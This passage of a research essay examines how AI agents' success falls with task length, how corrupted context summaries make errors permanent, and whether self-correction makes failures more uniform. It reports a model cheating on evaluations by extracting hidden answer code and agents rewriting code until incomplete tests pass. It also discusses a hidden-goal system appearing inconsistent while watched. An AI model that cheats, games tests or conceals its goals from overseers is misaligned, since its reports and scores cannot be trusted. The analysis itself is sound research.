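For a given horizon, an agent with a lower k succeeds more often on long tasks but less often on short ones. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 completes 20% of eight-hour tasks, compared with the 6% expected from a constant hazard. It also fails 16% of 12-minute tasks, compared with 7% under a constant hazard.

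The decline in success on longer tasks matters most when the work must be highly reliable. The next table shows the longest task an agent could complete at various success rates if its 50% horizon were ten hours.

| Required success rate | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

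The figures for 99% and above are extrapolations and deserve little trust. With the human value of k, the same formula gives a 99% horizon of less than half a second for a person with a ten-hour horizon. People can reliably do simple things that take longer than that, so the curve is probably wrong at high success rates, at least for people.

METR's curve, the log-logistic, also has two parameters and fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar in the middle but differ greatly at the ends, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. Under both curves, the hazard falls on long tasks rather than staying constant.

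METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. If one task in a hundred had a broken scoring program, for example, a perfect agent would score 99%.

### Whether a falling hazard means recovery

A falling hazard on METR's curves does not show that an agent recovers from mistakes or becomes less likely to fail as it works. Each attempt contributes one result, a score on a task of a certain length, and the curves compare short tasks with long ones. By the fifth hour of a task, an agent might have written tests that catch its later mistakes, or have understood the problem well enough to make fewer of them, but the curves don't measure changes within an attempt.

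A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the agent never recovers from errors. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of six hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 53 minutes. The hazard is constant within each kind. The agent then completes 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, as it would if k were 0.6. Almost all of its successes at eight hours are on easy tasks.

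METR's description of GPT-5 suggests that agents' results are a mixture of this kind. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, only 3% to 7% of these tasks would produce the same result in all six. The actual share was about two-thirds, so the outcome depends much more on which task the agent gets than the constant-hazard model implies.

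Ord noticed in 2025 that people's success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts, and suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also pointed out that the human data combine people of different ability, which could slow the decline as a mixture of tasks could. The lower k for people is therefore weak evidence that they correct more of their errors, although Ord still thinks the gap between people and agents is important.

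The estimated k changed little as models improved. According to Ord, nearly all of the progress came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lower the hazard by the same proportion at every task length. If newer models had begun to recover from every error, their success would have levelled off on long tasks, and k would have fallen towards zero. Instead, they seem to leave fewer lasting errors throughout. This is an inference from fitted curves, and the estimate of k for any one model is noisy. Ord was puzzled, for instance, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar estimated k to other agents, because its long 50% horizon and average 80% horizon should indicate a low k.

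Fewer lasting errors could mean fewer mistakes, more repairs or both. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. A steady k is compatible with this explanation because, in the permanent-error model described earlier, either doubling the speed of repair or halving the error rate nearly doubles the half-life without changing the shape of the decay.

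If the hazard falls as tasks get longer, cutting it by some factor also lengthens every horizon by more than that factor. The two factors are equal only if the hazard is constant, although Ord states in a 2025 essay that they are equal whatever the curve. When k is 0.6, halving the hazard at every length more than triples every horizon, and cutting it by about a third doubles them.

### The same pattern in real research work

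OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar pattern outside METR's tests. The November 2026 edition of its *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

If the hazard were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, well below the observed 35%. The success rates for the two groups imply a k of about 0.47 in March and 0.44 in October. The total hazard over a task (minus the natural logarithm of the success rate) fell by about half for both groups. Lasting errors therefore became much rarer while the shape of the curve barely changed, as in METR's data. This check is rough because it uses two broad groups of tasks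 and estimated success rates.

A mixture of easy and hard work could also explain the low k here. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models. If monitoring made up a larger share of the longer tasks, success would fall more slowly with length even if recovery were equally common in every kind of work.

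### The limits of the latest horizons

The newest models can complete tasks too long for METR's original tests to measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This makes it hard to tell whether success levels off on long tasks, where a model that recovered from all its errors would differ most from one that only made fewer.

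Cheating also complicates the measurement of time horizons. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the researchers detected and treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. A run that succeeds by cheating is not evidence that the agent can do the task or recover from mistakes while doing it.

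METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier set, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Mistakes on such tasks may also be harder to correct, because the agent has no failing test to show that its design is poor.

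Horizons in everyday work appear to be much shorter than those on benchmarks. In Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the 80% horizon for real internal tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its testers start out knowing little about a project, and an expert in the field might finish as much as ten times faster.

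These horizons look especially short because they require 80% success. OpenAI's October success rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about eight times Naam's 80% horizon. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the ratio would be about three. An agent can therefore complete a third of its four-to-eight-hour tasks and still fall short of 80% on half-hour tasks.

### Corrections that arrive too late

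A model that makes a mistake in a chain of thought can still reread the problem and its earlier reasoning. An agent on a long task may not be able to, because its software often replaces old text with a summary when the context fills up. If the summary keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the evidence behind it, the agent can no longer check the conclusion.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested how this affects external feedback. In a typical problem, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each. A false note lists the pens at $27 in total, which makes the bill $55 instead of $46. After the model accepts the wrong total, it receives either a vague correction that something is wrong or one that identifies the pen subtotal as the error, but neither gives the answer.

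Llama 3.1 8B could often recover from an error while the full conversation remained in context. A correction that named the error worked in 79% of attempts after one further turn that used the wrong figure, and in 50% after eight. A vague correction worked in 42% after one turn and 4% after eight. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from 24 attempts, but the drop for vague corrections is large. Feedback seems to become less effective as the model builds more on its error, even when the context still contains everything needed to find it.

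Kwon then started a new session in which the model had only a short note about the first one. When the note kept the wrong total but dropped the list of purchases, neither Llama nor the much stronger Grok 4.3 ever recovered the right total, even when the correction named the error. No model could have done so, because the note didn't include the numbers needed to calculate it. When a note with the same length limit kept the purchases and dropped the total, both models recovered the right total in 99% to 100% of attempts.

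Both models declined to answer when the note was empty. When the note contained the wrong total, Grok repeated it in 57% of attempts. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models still declined when they could reply in ordinary text. But when the reply had to be a number, as many software tools require, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong total in 72% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it every time. A wrong summary can therefore be worse than none, especially if the agent has no way to report that it doesn't know.

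Kwon also tested what happens when an agent repeatedly summarises its work. At each step, the model learned of one purchase, gave the running total, and passed a note of at most 200 characters to the next step. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first step and sent a correction after the last step. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in that order.

| Steps in the chain | Wrong totals, on average | Recovered after correction, purchases dropped | Recovered after correction, purchases kept |
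|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 12% and 19% | 100% and 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 and 1.4 | 17% and 12% | 88% and 100% |
| 4 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 8% and 0% | 75% and 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 and 7.0 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

In chains of eight steps, one planted error left about seven of the eight totals wrong. Chains without a planted error had no wrong totals, so repeated summarising did not cause mistakes by itself. Keeping the list of purchases worked until the list exceeded the 200-character limit. At eight steps the list never fitted, and the stronger model failed as completely as the weaker one.

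The error's spread from one step to seven is unsurprising. Each running total includes the previous one, so an agent that adds every later purchase correctly still reports a wrong total, as in Serval's experiment with an altered count. More importantly, the error became permanent when the summary discarded the purchases, even though nobody had yet taken any irreversible action.

How often this happens in practice depends on how agents write their summaries. Kwon designed the worst notes to lose the evidence, so they were certain to fail. In a test with a widely used summarising tool, recovery from a correction on arithmetic problems was 38% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the summaries and 88% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them. Better models may remove much of the problem. A more elaborate memory system did not benefit in the same way, because it buried the few relevant numbers among many others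 it had generated.

Many agents can also go back to the original evidence. A programming agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a test, whereas Kwon's models had only the note. The risk is greatest for information that existed only in the discarded text, such as the reason for a decision or a detail a customer mentioned once.

Cheng and colleagues' results on wrong drafts, described earlier, suggested that removing a failed attempt from the context might help a model recover. In Kwon's experiment, Llama recovered in 95% of attempts when the note held both the purchases and the wrong total, and in all of them when it held only the purchases. Preserving the evidence matters most in such a cleanup, and removing the old conclusion gives a weak model a small additional benefit.

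### Actions that cannot be undone

Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong person, may be impossible to undo once the agent acts. The agent has to catch these beforehand, so its reliability depends partly on recognizing when not to act.

Kwon tested this with simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent had to exchange an item. The agent's note recorded a wrong exchange but not what the customer had asked for. The agent then had to take exactly one action, and only one of the two versions of the test allowed it to transfer the case to a person.

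| Model | Wrong exchange, transfer available | Transferred to a person | Wrong exchange, no transfer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 3% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 47% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 100% | 4% |

Four of these models almost never made the wrong exchange when they could pass the case on. Without that option, two made it in most attempts and a third in nearly half. Only Claude Opus 4.8 usually refused to act, on the grounds that the exchange was irreversible and it lacked the details behind the decision. The test has only 12 different cases, but the contrast is large. The rate at which errors become permanent therefore depends partly on the software around the model, and developers can lower it without changing the model.

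It is hard to tell how much of an agent's recovery from errors to credit to the model, because the surrounding software, often called the harness, may include saved checkpoints, automatic retries and rules about which actions need approval. Chen and colleagues find that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness, and they regard how to divide credit between the two as an unresolved measurement problem. A rise in an agent's time horizon may therefore come from better recovery tools as well as from a model that recovers better by itself.

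### Recovery with a person's help

The external feedback that corrects an agent often comes from a person. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* ("OpenAI says its AI agents already do 3.1 times more work"). The Ukrainian outlet adds that agents depend more on checking, clearer instructions and changes of course as tasks get longer and more complex.

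The figure shows that many long tasks succeed only with help, but it does not measure how many errors the agents failed to repair. A person may step in to correct a mistake, supply a missing fact or change the goal. An intervention might also save an hour of work that the agent would eventually have completed alone. To separate these cases, researchers would need to record why each person intervened and let some of the same runs continue without help.

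Interventions during a run also miss errors that nobody notices until later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which covers OpenAI's November figures, reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. An agent that wrongly treats a task as finished stops checking its work, so even errors it could easily have fixed remain until someone else finds them.

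## What self-correction does to the consistency of failures

Two agents can fail equally often even if one makes a new mistake on every attempt and the other repeats the same mistake each time. Self-correction could change the proportion of new to repeated mistakes as well as the total number, which matters for a dispute about how advanced AI is likely to go wrong.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Many arguments about AI risk assume that a highly intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently, so that even a slightly wrong goal could end in disaster. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption in a blog post, proposing the "hot mess" hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If so, advanced AI would be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily.

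Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey of researchers he knew. Five of them ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and six ranked the same list by how well each one's behaviour fitted a single consistent goal. Within each category, the more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent, but the six disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also pointed out that an agent can become more effective while becoming less coherent, if its abilities grow faster than its coherence falls. In *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Jakub similarly objects that the danger depends on how much influence a system has over its surroundings.

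Compounding errors would support the hypothesis, because an AI that pursues a wrong goal for months has to get through a long chain of steps, and without repair, random errors would push it off course in a different direction each time. Suppose each step moves an agent off its path by a random amount, typically one unit. After 100 steps it is typically 10 units from its path, and after 10,000 steps, 100 units. If the agent also corrects a tenth of its deviation at each step, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3 units, however long the task.

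An agent that corrects itself moves towards the state it believes it should be in. If that belief is wrong, self-correction reliably leads it to the wrong outcome. As models get better at recovering from slips, the argument that compounding errors will stop them from achieving a wrong goal over a long task gets weaker.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the hypothesis into something they could measure in language models. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the team. They had a model attempt the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of the separate attempts around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

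error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The table shows this calculation for ten attempts at a four-option question whose correct answer is A. Each attempt counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others.

| Answers in ten attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
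| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy, but the wrong answers agree only in the second. The last row has the fewest errors and the highest error-incoherence, because its one mistake differs from the model's usual answer. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy.

The experiments date from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their own attitudes to safety, such as whether they would resist being switched off. They also tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench). Each question or task had at least 30 attempts. For the science and knowledge questions, the prompt included one of ten sets of example questions,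 with three attempts per set, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt. In the programming tasks, the researchers scored every test separately, so two failed attempts count as inconsistent if they fail different tests.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

On every task, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

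The models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, and their errors there were also less consistent. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, considers this result trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. That doesn't follow, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If a question becomes harder while the tempting wrong answer stays the same, error-incoherence falls, as it does from 90% to 40% between the last row of the table and the second.

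The finding is only a correlation, and it has at least three possible explanations. Long chains may cause inconsistency, because each extra step is another chance for attempts to diverge. Hard questions may cause both long chains and inconsistent answers. Or a model that has already made a mistake may write more as it tries to recover, and succeed on some attempts but not others.

To control for question difficulty, the researchers divided the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. The programming tasks showed the same pattern when they divided attempts by number of actions. So question difficulty can't fully explain why longer attempts have higher error-incoherence.

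The similar accuracy also counts against the simplest recovery explanation, in which the long attempts are just the failed ones. It doesn't rule out one in which models usually repair the early slip. Planted errors lengthen a chain, as described earlier, but only modestly in most models.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation that doesn't depend on how models reason. Many questions may have only one or two answers that a short argument can make plausible, while a long argument can make a case for almost any option. Any solver would then give more varied answers after longer reasoning. This fits the similar accuracy of the two halves, because error-incoherence can rise at equal accuracy if the wrong answers spread over more options.

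The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* attributes errors more directly to length. Its author suspects that models lose track of information from early in a long context, and proposes testing this by repeating the information just before the model decides. If the errors disappear, forgetting caused them. The post reports no results, and the idea seems better suited to long programming sessions than to a one-paragraph science question.

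Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that changes the length of reasoning instead of observing it. Researchers could take many half-finished chains for one question, insert a wrong step, a correct step, harmless extra text or nothing, chosen at random, and then continue each chain dozens of times. If length itself causes inconsistency, harmless text should make the final answers vary more. If recovery causes it, only the wrong step should both lengthen the chains and make the answers vary more. If the difficulty of the question causes it, none of the insertions should have much effect. von Recum and colleagues' planted-error data already include eight continuations per change, so a rough version would only require comparing the final answers with one another as well as with the answer key.

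### Reasoning budgets and backtracking

The closest thing to such an experiment is the setting that lets users choose how much a model reasons. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Since larger budgets also lengthen the reasoning, this weighs against the view that length alone makes answers inconsistent. The reduction in incoherence was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts.

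Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they leave more room for backtracking and error correction. They didn't test this, partly because companies don't disclose how the budgets work. A fall in error-incoherence means that variance fell by a larger proportion than squared bias, as one would expect if models were repairing random slips. But the fall could also occur if a model used the extra room to work through a problem several times and report the most common result, without finding a fault in any attempt.

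Averaging of this kind lowers error-incoherence. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as expected mathematically. If variance and squared bias start out equal, averaging 32 answers reduces error-incoherence from 50% to 3%. An agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't return the world to its earlier state before each new attempt.

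The only evidence on backtracking itself is a count of the word "Wait" in Qwen3's chains of thought. Its frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on the science questions, and the two rose together on the general-knowledge questions. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion that backtracking reduces error-incoherence, since the word is a poor measure of self-correction and models may write it more on questions that confuse them.

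A better test would use the method of Kang and colleagues, who marked every answer that a model stated in its chain. With many chains for each question, researchers could calculate error-incoherence separately for the first and final answers. The difference would be the effect of everything the model did in between, though this would miss corrections made before the first answer.

### Criticism and replies

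In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects most strongly to the word "incoherence", which the researchers originally used without qualification. In ordinary English the word suggests a confused agent, but the measure is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost perfectly incoherent while hardly ever failing, and RobertM sees no reason to find that reassuring.

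He also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. The results are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest. Incoherence increased most clearly with size in tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, trained to imitate a program descending towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, which the team interprets as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. RobertM replies that the small versions were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a wrong goal.

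One of the researchers conceded in the comments that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished it from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other. The team's blog post now uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, but the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* keeps the original word.

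David Johnston, another commenter, defended the basic idea. He argued that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would keep finding the same best route to that goal. If so, inconsistent failures are some evidence against a hidden wrong goal. RobertM replied that a system concealing its goal would look friendly and inconsistent for as long as anyone was measuring it. Johnston himself considered the results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. That seems right, because the tests reward correct answers and offer little opportunity to pursue anything else.

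### Repeated runs of newer agents

Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements on models released in 2026, but some newer work on agents includes repeated runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. The agent solved 77 tasks every time, never solved 28, and succeeded in 68% of runs overall. The 28 unsolved tasks therefore produced about 58% of all failures. If each run is scored as a pass or a fail, these figures imply an error-incoherence between 10% and 23%.

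That figure is low, but pass-or-fail scoring treats every failure on a task as identical, even though the agent may have failed an unsolved task in eight different ways. Scoring each software test separately, as Hägele and colleagues did, might give a much higher figure.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran each of 432 experimental conditions five times and found that about 54% of the variation in agents' scores came from differences between runs of the same setup. This figure compares variation between runs with variation between setups. A mistake that every setup made every time would not show up in either, so the figure is not a measure of error-incoherence.

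### Whether correction leaves more uniform failures

A model can repair only the errors it sometimes recognises. This suggests that self-correction removes the slips a model makes on some attempts and leaves the mistakes it makes every time, so the remaining failures are fewer but more alike.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is always right on 40. On another 10, a misconception makes it give the same wrong answer every time. On each of the other 50, it slips in 40% of attempts, and every slip on a given question produces the same wrong answer. The table shows what happens if self-correction catches some slips but no misconceptions.

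| Share of slips caught | Failures per 100 questions | Failures due to misconceptions | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 33% | 40% |
| 50% | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 15 | 67% | 30% |
| 95% | 11 | 91% | 9% |

The misconceptions come to dominate, but error-incoherence barely changes at first. Catching half the slips leaves it at 40%, because a rare slip counts as more inconsistent than a common one. A study using this measure alone could therefore miss a real shift towards uniform failures.

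Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, provide the closest evidence for the inference. They asked Qwen and Llama models of different sizes short questions about science and trivia, and called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. None of these models was a reasoning model, so the study shows the effect of size rather than self-correction. Its results agree with Hägele and colleagues' results on easy questions but do not show what happens on problems that need long reasoning.

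Self-consistent errors were also harder for the models themselves to detect. Tan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B whether its answers to the science questions were true. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its replies scored 0.67 at separating right answers from inconsistent errors, but only 0.53 for self-consistent errors. Comparing repeated attempts, a common way to find unreliable answers, often performed at or below the level of guessing. Evidence from a second model helped in every test, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

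*FrontierPhysics* (2026) analysed 168 attempts at physics research tasks by GPT-6 Astra, a recent reasoning model. One typical failure was "circular self-verification", in which the agent's check relied on the same wrong assumption as its result and so could not expose the mistake.

Similarly, a model trained with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same score. It can learn from mistakes it makes only some of the time, because the failed attempts score lower than the successful ones.

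Correction can also make failures less uniform. If a model that always made a certain mistake learns to catch it in 40% of attempts, its error-incoherence on that question rises from 0% to 40%. Correction also adds randomness when a model changes a right answer to a wrong one or replaces one wrong answer with another. External feedback weakens the inference further, because a failing test can expose a bug that the model would never have detected on its own.

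The evidence suggests that self-correction makes failures more consistent when models check their own work on short factual questions. There is much less evidence for long tasks with good external feedback. More consistent failures need not come from a wrong goal, because a model that repeatedly gets the same fact wrong is also biased in the statistical sense.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's failure to meet its training objective and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. Self-correction can help with the first but not the second, which resembles a wrong goal. For example, a programming agent rewarded for passing tests will revise its code until the tests pass, even if the tests omit something the user needs. If the training objective is poorly specified, the researchers expect this gap to account for most of the remaining error as models improve,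 so they recommend more work on it. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind, so the size of such a gap can't be estimated from their measurements.
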